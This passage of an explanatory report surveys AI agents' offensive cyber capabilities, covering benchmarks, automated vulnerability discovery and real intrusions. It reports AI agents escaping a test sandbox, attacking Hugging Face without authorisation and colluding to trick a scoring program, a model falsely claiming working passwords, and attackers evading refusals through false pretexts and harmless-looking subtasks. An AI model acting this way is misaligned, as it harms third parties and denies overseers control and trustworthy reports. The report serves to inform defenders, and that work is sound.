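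His advice to companies is mostly familiar. He recommends disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. But he wants companies to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours instead of days. He also advises treating any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### What changes when somebody defends

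The attacks that AISI simulated would be detectable, according to Haigh, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. The median attack took 15 hours, which gives an attentive team a good chance to intervene. The fastest attempt took just over five hours, so it could start after staff leave in the evening and finish before midnight. An agent that also had to stay unnoticed would probably work more slowly and might fail more often. Evasion was the one category of Irregular's self-contained challenges in which GPT-6 Astra still failed about half the time.

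In attack/defence contests, agents both attack and defend. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such contests, run with CAI. Two teams of agents competed in each contest, giving 46 results for attack and 46 for defence. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Measure of success | Share | Results out of 46 |
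|---|---|---|
| The attacker gained initial access | 28.3% | 13 |
| The defender fixed a vulnerability | 54.3% | 25 |
| The defender fixed one and kept the service available | 23.9% | 11 |
| The defender did both and prevented every intrusion | 15.2% | 7 |

By the loosest measure, defenders succeeded almost twice as often as attackers, and the difference was statistically significant. But more than half of their fixes interrupted the service they were supposed to protect. When success also required keeping the service running, the defenders' advantage disappeared. Companies usually need their services to stay available, so the stricter measures are closer to what matters in practice.

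The researchers found no significant difference between attackers and defenders by those stricter measures, but the two sides may still have differed. With 46 results, the attackers' true success rate could be from 17% to 43%, and the defenders' rate by the strictest measure could be well below that. The agents also used models from 2025 and competed on small, deliberately vulnerable machines. The experiments are therefore more useful for showing how much the result depends on the definition of a successful defence than for predicting which side will win in 2026.

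### Agents and professionals on a live network

The test by Lin and colleagues on a live university network is also the best direct comparison between agents and professional testers. It included ten professionals, six existing agents and two configurations of the researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS. The better configuration, which combined several models, came second overall, behind one professional. It reported 11 vulnerabilities, of which nine were real. The existing agents did worse than most of the professionals.

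ARTEMIS worked methodically through long lists of machines and could send copies of itself to investigate several leads at once, while a person had to choose one. The professionals gave up on one old server because modern web browsers would not open its management page. ARTEMIS, which worked from a command line, opened the page and found a flaw behind it. But it missed a serious flaw that most of the professionals found in a Windows computer that testers could control only through a graphical window.

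Running ARTEMIS with GPT-5 alone cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. But the configuration that came second cost about $59 an hour, so only the weaker version was much cheaper, and nearly half of its reports were false. A company has to pay someone to check those reports. False reports matter less to an attacker, who loses only the time spent trying to exploit a flaw that doesn't exist.

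Lin and colleagues scored participants on the flaws they found across the network and did not require them to take over all of it. The study therefore shows that agents can search a large, untidy real network about as well as good professionals. Zero Energy tested the complementary skill of following a single attack path to its end, using a small, tidy network. No published test combines a large live network, a complete takeover and defenders who try to stop the agent.

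### Novices with agents

Agents that can work through a whole attack could matter most when used by people who lack the skill to carry one out themselves. In RAND's research, AI gave people no statistically significant advantage on hacking tasks that an agent later solved by itself. A likely reason is that a novice with a chatbot still has to understand its suggestions, carry them out and notice when something has gone wrong, while an agent does all of this itself.

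Sperisen and colleagues measured what the agent could do, so their conclusion about novices depends on how much work the agent would leave to them. Somebody still has to choose a target, get a connection to it and find a model that won't refuse. They may also have to make decisions that the agent handles badly, such as whether to stop when a defender seems to have noticed the attack. Those tasks require judgement and some organisation, but much less technical knowledge than the intrusion. Zero Energy also suggests that a human attacker would need less technical knowledge, since the agents needed no help between receiving their objective and reaching it. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the size of the benefit to novices remains unknown.

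## Finding unknown vulnerabilities in real software

An intruder can do a lot with stolen passwords and published flaws, but may need a zero-day if the target's owner has patched the flaws and secured its accounts. A single zero-day in a popular browser or database also works against every organisation that uses the product, while a stolen password usually opens one account.

### How automated discovery works

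Security researchers have long automated part of the search with fuzzers, programs that feed millions of random or slightly altered inputs to the software under test and record which ones crash it. Mayhem, the winner of DARPA's 2016 contest, relied partly on fuzzing. A fuzzer doesn't understand the code, so it rarely gets past a check that requires, say, a correctly encoded web address. A language model can read the code, work out what the check requires and write an input that passes.

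Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they search for flaws at Anthropic:

1. The model rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes data from the internet gets a 5.
2. Many copies of an agent start work, each on a different file. An agent reads the code and guesses where a flaw might be.
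3. The agent runs the software on an isolated machine to test its guess, and repeats this as often as necessary.
4. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it.
5. Another agent reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.
6. Human professionals reproduce the most serious flaws before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, the people who look after the software.

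The search is cheap compared with expert labour. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have predicted which run would succeed.

#### Why confirmation is the bottleneck

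Most code is sound, so even a small rate of false alarms can swamp the real findings. Let r be the share of functions in a program that contain a flaw, s the chance that an agent flags a flawed function, and f the chance that it wrongly flags a sound one. The share of its reports that are genuine is then

rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

Suppose one function in 500 has a flaw, and an agent flags 80% of the flawed functions and 1% of the sound ones. Only 14% of its reports would be genuine. If a test then removed 99 of every 100 false alarms without losing any real flaws, 94% of the remaining reports would be genuine.

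Such a test exists for memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory that it shouldn't touch. A tool called Address Sanitizer stops the program when this happens. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on these flaws partly for that reason. They sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were genuine.

Logic flaws are harder to confirm. A login page that lets someone in without a password doesn't crash, so recognizing the flaw requires knowing what the page is for. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have their near-perfect check for these flaws. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who works on an AI hacking tool called XBOW, argues in NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* that nobody should trust a language model's claim that a flaw exists. XBOW uses conventional programs to verify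 its models' findings.

### Why a flaw is not yet an attack

A confirmed crash shows that the software has a defect, but an attacker usually wants to run commands or steal data. Modern systems have several layers of protection against this. For example, they place code at random memory addresses, and browsers run each web page in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to the rest of the computer. One flaw often allows only one forbidden action, such as reading a little memory, so an attacker may need one flaw to find where code and data are in memory, another to change them and a third to escape the sandbox.

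The table shows how far Mythos Preview got with some of the flaws that it found.

| Software | Flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 27 years old | An attacker could crash a machine remotely |
| FFmpeg, a video library | 16 years old | A crash; the researchers think an exploit would be difficult |
| A program that separates customers' virtual machines | Age not stated | A possible crash, but no working exploit |
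| Linux kernel, from another machine | Several flaws | No working exploit after several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, from an ordinary user's account | Chains of two to four flaws | Full control of the machine, in nearly a dozen cases |
| FreeBSD's file-sharing server | 17 years old | Full control over the internet without a password |

On Linux, Mythos Preview's success depended on where it started. From an ordinary account, it could gain administrator access, but it could not break in from outside, even though some of the flaws it found were reachable from another machine. The FreeBSD flaw was much more dangerous, partly because several of the usual protections happened not to cover that part of the code.

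AI models' ability to find flaws and their ability to exploit them have developed at different speeds. Anthropic's researchers took 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages, and gave each model five attempts to exploit each one. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit in 2 of the 250 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks worried them most.

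Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out the limits of the Firefox test. Every attempt started from a crash someone had already found, the test left out the browser's sandbox, and nobody outside Anthropic had replicated it. These conditions make 72% a poor estimate of how often the model could take over a real browser. But they applied equally to both models, so they don't explain the gap between 2 successes and 181.

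### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA held a second contest for automated systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. The 2016 contest had used artificial programs on a purpose-built computer architecture, but this one used real open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes the aim as securing the software that healthcare, energy and other infrastructure depends on. The projects included curl, a tool for transferring data, and Wireshark, which analyses network traffic.

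In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final with access to the organisers' records and the teams' code. Some of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. Forty-two teams had entered, and the seven finalists' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most of them by hand, taking inspiration from historical ones, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Some tasks required a system to search a whole project, and others to check a recent change. To prove a flaw existed, the system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. A proof earned up to two points and a correct patch up to six, and later submissions earned fewer points.

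DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all the planted flaws, although DARPA at one point describes it as a share of the flaws the teams identified, which would be 80%.

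The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these and patches for 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in further prizes for applying their systems to important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more vulnerabilities by March 2026.

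#### How hard the planted flaws were

Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, with no language model, on the contest software under favourable conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C software but only 4 of the 23 in Java software, where inputs tend to need a more complicated structure. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. This is good evidence that language models added something, although 15 of the 22 were in tasks that showed the system which code had changed.

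The final ranking depended heavily on reliability. The second- and third-place systems stopped working partway through, while the winning system kept scoring until the end. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

Patches are also hard to verify. The researchers gave two simple AI agents the contest's flaws to fix. Experts then checked the patches that had passed every automatic test and judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

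#### What $152 buys

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per competition task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that this means $152 per success, where a success could be a proof, a patch, a correct verdict on a security alert, or a bundle linking these together. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies

$359,000 ÷ $152 ≈ 2,360 successes

This figure probably counts duplicates, because it is higher than the teams could have reached without them. If all seven had proved, patched and bundled every planted flaw and judged all 13 alerts correctly, they would have had 7 × (3 × 63 + 13) = 1,414 successes, or 1,939 with the 25 real flaws included. One system did repeat itself, generating more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it crashed.

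Dividing the total by the 79 different flaws the systems found, planted or real, gives about $4,500 per flaw, including patching. Several teams paid to find the same flaws, which raises this figure, but it excludes the two years of work that went into building the systems. All the systems used models from 2025 or earlier, so their results are weak evidence about the limits of later models.

### Bug-bounty leaderboards

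Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws in their products. HackerOne hosts these programmes and ranks the people and companies that take part. In June 2025, XBOW became the first AI product from a company to top HackerOne's US leaderboard by reputation. Reputation measures how many vulnerabilities an entrant has found and how important each one is, according to HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins in The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025). An entrant can therefore rank highly by finding many moderately important flaws, which suits a program that can test many websites at once.

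The company behind the tool, also called XBOW, has published what happened to its nearly 1,060 reports.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed by the company concerned | 130 |
| Accepted, but mostly not fixed | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative, but not treated as a vulnerability to fix | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with a decision, companies accepted 433, or 49%. Counting duplicates raises the share to 72%. They probably should count in a measure of skill, since a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first. XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submitting it, so neither figure shows how accurate the tool is by itself.

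Other companies have since claimed top places on HackerOne's leaderboards. FireCompass (2026) reports that its agent, with a computing budget of about $5,000 a month, was third on the US board, second on another and first in a category for newcomers. All three rankings covered only businesses testing web applications. FireCompass calls them "point-in-time peaks", because HackerOne recalculates its boards daily and resets them every quarter. Shinobi, another AI tester, was first on the business leaderboard on 10 August 2026. With so many boards and dates, several companies can truthfully claim to have led in the same year.

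Tenzai's 2026 win, which Metz reported, was also on HackerOne, and Tenzai used open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's controls. Tenzai's scaffold and expertise presumably contributed, so someone who only downloaded the same models could not expect the same result. But the win is evidence that finding flaws in live systems no longer requires the most closely guarded models.

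Bug bounties test AI on real products, and companies have a reason to reject weak reports because they pay for good ones. This makes bug bounty rankings better evidence of practical skill than scores on hacking puzzles. However, entrants choose their own targets, have the owners' permission to test them, and can report a flaw without using it to take over a network.

### Claude Mythos Preview's findings

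In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software within weeks. Few outsiders can check that total. The most convincing individual result comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. The flaws were probably real, since Mozilla fixed them, but the number doesn't show how many were dangerous. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, of which 400 were high- or critical-severity.

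#### XBOW's test

Anthropic invited XBOW to test Mythos Preview before announcing the model. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a benchmark of open-source web applications in versions with known vulnerabilities. An attempt succeeded only if the agent demonstrated a working way to exploit the flaw within 80 actions. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 missed 30 of 100 vulnerabilities, for example, a 42% reduction would mean that Mythos Preview missed about 17, and a 55% reduction would mean that it missed 13 or 14.

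The model was weaker at showing that a flaw was exploitable, and it tended to overstate the practical importance of what it found. It also did worse without access to the running website than without access to the source code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. In practice, many flaws come from how an owner has configured or combined software, and reading the application's code would not reveal them. XBOW sells tests of live websites, so this conclusion suits its business, but it is plausible.

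XBOW found that a cheaper model given more time could be more accurate than Mythos Preview for less money. Anthropic planned to charge five times as much for Mythos Preview as for an Opus model. The test also used flaws that were already public, so a newer model may have been trained on descriptions of some of them, which could explain part of its advantage.

Security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that the model is better than others at finding vulnerabilities. His post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls this idea "just not true" and blames uncritical press coverage for it. XBOW's results contradict him when models are compared per attempt, at least for the models available at the time, but partly support him when they are compared on the same budget. Schneier also objects that Anthropic withholds the details others would need to check its claims.

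Anthropic partly answers that objection by publishing a hash of each report, a short string calculated from the full text. Changing even one word would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can verify that it hasn't changed since the hash was published. But the hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real, and outsiders can't judge that until the details are public.

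### How many of the flaws are genuine and severe

The next table tracks the flaws that Anthropic's models found in open-source software. The May figures come from Help Net Security and cover Mythos Preview. The November figures come from a dashboard by Anthropic (2026) and also cover its other models.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
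| Confirmed as genuine | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they had reviewed by November, but they had reviewed only 17% of the total. Echo, a software security company, warned that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic gives priority to the flaws that look most serious, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases at their request. The "genuine" category includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

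Even if few flaws have been fixed, the rest may be real. Anthropic says human review limits the whole process, and maintainers need time to write patches. But a fix is stronger evidence that a flaw is real than a confirmation from a firm Anthropic hired.

#### Severity

Anthropic's claims about the severity of the flaws its model found have weakened as more people have checked them. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. They projected from this that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as genuine, but only 1,094, or 62% of those assessed, as high or critical.

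Maintainers are even stricter about which flaws they rate as severe. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's severe ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5), and with fewer if they rated any flaws severe that Claude did not. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and took the ratings from Anthropic's records.

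Mythos Preview's highest severity ratings were the least reliable. Among 27 published flaws, it had rated eight as critical, and only one kept that rating, according to Help Net Security. One of the others was in Temporal, a tool for coordinating automated tasks. Its maintainers rated the flaw low because an attacker would already need to have a privileged internal password to exploit it. A model that reads only the source code may lack information about how people normally install a product or who can reach it. The maintainer of curl received five reports. Three were false, one described a harmless bug, and one described a real vulnerability.

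Anthropic projected in May that the 6,202 flaws its model had rated high or critical would include nearly 3,900 that deserved the rating. This assumes that the 4,450 unreviewed flaws were as good as the reviewed ones. If only half as many of them deserved it, or about 31%, the total would be

1,094 + 0.31 × 4,450 ≈ 2,500

The claim that the model found thousands of severe flaws is therefore fairly robust if the outside firms' ratings are accurate. It would be wrong only if fewer than about one in five of the unreviewed flaws were severe, which would leave the total below 2,000.

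There is much less evidence that thousands of these flaws would be useful to an attacker. The dashboard counts confirmed, reported and fixed flaws but not working exploits. The Linux results suggest that the number of working exploits could be much smaller, because the system's other defences may stop an attacker from using a real and potentially serious flaw.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

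In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can build exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore also tested it on 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also discovered two zero-days and used them in an attack. The zero-days are stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score, because the model can't have memorised flaws that nobody had reported.

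Irregular found the same kind of improvement across its 226 challenges on current products. The table groups the success rates by the difficulty Irregular had predicted.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human predictions of difficulty were a poor guide to what the models found difficult. Astra's zero-days varied in importance. One allowed an attacker with network access to run commands on a widely used database server. Another let a phone app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. A third affected a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

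#### Why OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them.
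- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new way of attacking a hardened target and carry out the attack from start to finish.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI cited benchmarks and expert-led tests on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. In the operating system test, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These results came from a version with fewer restrictions than the one most customers get.

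OpenAI's description of the model fits the first condition best. The published examples show that Astra can find zero-days and turn them into complete attacks on protected software. They are weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" systems, and OpenAI doesn't say how many it means. The examples also don't show how much the experts guided the work. AISI's Zero Energy results, published three months later, are more directly relevant to the second condition, because Astra planned and completed a long attack without help, although nobody was defending the network.

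Irregular's conclusion about hardened targets is more cautious than OpenAI's, though both could be correct if Astra can defeat some hardened systems but not most. OpenAI also had reason to treat the model as dangerous if it was unsure, because its framework requires it to add protections before releasing a dangerous model. But the designation also advertises the model's abilities to customers who want to test their own security.

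"Critical" in the threshold's name refers to the level of risk, not to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's expert-led tests involved a browser and an operating system. Both are common in banks and power companies, where a flaw could give an intruder a way in, but neither test involved a payment network or the equipment that controls a power station.

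## Intrusions into real networks by AI agents

AI agents have broken into real organisations, in some cases under the direction of spies or criminals. In other cases, a developer was testing its own agents and they attacked outside systems without being told to. The victims had not agreed to a test. These intrusions are harder to interpret than test results because attackers don't publish their failures and victims seldom describe their defences in full.

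### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude Code to break into networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It lists technology companies and government agencies among the victims, but doesn't say whether the group got into a bank or a chemical company.

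The human operators chose the targets. Claude mapped the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. It needed the operators' approval to move from surveying a target to exploiting it, to use stolen passwords on further machines, and to finalize which data to take. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators told it they worked for security companies and were testing clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time.

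Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which at their peak came several times a second. The human share appears even smaller in the report's two worked examples. In one, Claude works for one to four hours and a person spends 2 to 10 minutes on review. In the other, Claude works for two to six hours and a person spends 5 to 20 minutes. If longer reviews go with longer sessions, people accounted for only 3% to 5% of the total time. Neither percentage measures control, because the most important decision, such as whether to attack a government agency, may take an operator only five minutes.

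Anthropic's account is difficult to check because the company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would let other companies look for the same intruder. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic on the group's nationality, the number of victims and the model's share of the work. Anthropic also sells AI and recommends it for defence in the same report. But the story is awkward for the company, since its own product carried out the attacks and its safeguards did not stop them at first. The basic facts are probably right, but the claim that the operation was highly sophisticated is more doubtful. Anthropic says the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools and used its custom software mostly to connect them to Claude.

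Claude also falsely claimed to have working passwords and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in GPT-5 on their university network, but both cases involve models from 2025.

Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. It could do this only because the group used its service. A developer cannot see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on private computers.

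### A zero-day that criminals developed with AI

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals working together planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the check after the password at login, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The criminals would still have needed a valid user name and password for each victim.

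Google has "high confidence" that a model helped to both find and exploit the flaw. Much of its published evidence is the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, tutorial-like comments, and an invented severity score. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the script, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google adds that language models are increasingly good at spotting this kind of flaw. The tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the tool's security rule, a logic flaw that a fuzzer would probably miss.

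Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch, and Google thinks it may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered the attack. This is only one case, compared with the thousands of flaws that Anthropic's models have found for defenders, but criminals have every reason to keep their discoveries secret.

### ARTEX and similar attack tools

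ARTEX is a free, open-source scaffold for penetration testing. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained* that a user supplies a target and an objective, and ARTEX divides the objective into tasks for several agents. The agents scan the target, look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, while the user watches on a dashboard and can step in.

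ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, has no model of its own and connects to others, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports the FBI's finding that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. Those models were capable and fairly cheap, and the FBI saw no sign of safeguards when a user described the work as penetration testing.

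On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had used the tool ARTEX since at least August against many industries, including finance and energy. It said that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Like the five-hour attempt on Zero Energy, these were the fastest cases, not typical ones. The developer had withdrawn ARTEX on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies and a commercial version remain available. Shivam reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted an ARTEX dashboard. Some of them presumably belonged to legitimate testers.

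iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main known attacks:

- A Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three South Korean banks, Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects had stolen about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.
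- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, attacked more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine, according to the security company CrowdStrike.
- In October a group called Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with China, compromised ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management and backup software, and used this to try to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts.

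Reports of the ConnectWise case differ on how many customer environments the attackers entered. Infosecurity Magazine writes that the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250. The FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), mentions only "attempted authentication" against them. Huntress, another security company, found at least 162 environments that the attackers had compromised.

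The FBI also says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once. This is plausible, given how much of the work the agents do, but the published cases support it only weakly. Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 are not novices, and little is publicly known about the others' skills.

Running costs may not hold attackers back for long. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign that Amazon observed through decoy machines, in which ARTEX agents stole companies' access keys for paid AI models. The attackers then used those keys to run more agents at the victims' expense, and these agents looked for more keys.

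On 1 December the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers were using several such tools to "accelerate and scale intrusions". Besides ARTEX, it named Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Google had already seen a group with suspected links to China use HexStrike against a Japanese technology company.

Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* describes Countershift, the FBI's defensive response, as a 90-day campaign that started on 30 November, in which all 55 field offices help organisations prepare for automated attacks. It is meant for banks and utilities, among others. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, its guidance covers six topics, including how to keep essential services going during an attack.

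Intrusions may have become more common. El Balad's *FBI يطلق برنامجاً لمواجهة الهجمات السيبرانية المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* reports on a Reuters survey of 16 technology, security and insurance companies, several of which recorded 30% to 100% more intrusions in October than before. The sample is small, and the figures do not separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

### The Hugging Face breach

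Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own agents had been involved.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never intended to release on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to build working exploits. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents left the isolated test environment and reached the public internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, and attacked it.

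Investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents were trying to do. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's technical analysis of about 17,600 recovered actions. Hugging Face believes the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and that they then worked together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting it. Information about how the test is scored would be more useful to such agents than the intended solutions. About 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, so both motives could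 have played a part.

The agents had a reason to cheat because some of the test's tasks may have been impossible. The test's creators had said so, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

#### How soon anyone noticed

The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

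| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to unexpected agent activity during an ExploitGym run; staff decide not to stop the run |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have compromised part of its research systems and shuts that part down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
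| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the breach, informs Hugging Face and stops the test |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had regained internet access, even though it had found a serious compromise by agents in the same test only days before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The outside investigation doesn't explain why. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the earlier alerts.

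Hugging Face was quicker, but the agents still reached its most sensitive systems. Its automated monitoring, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, but most of the attack happened over a weekend. The company later changed its procedures so that a serious alert reaches a staff member within minutes on any day. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy, although the Hugging Face attack involved many agents sharing discoveries, while only one agent at a time attacked Zero Energy.

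When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack records, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records looked like an attack. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

#### How well Hugging Face was defended

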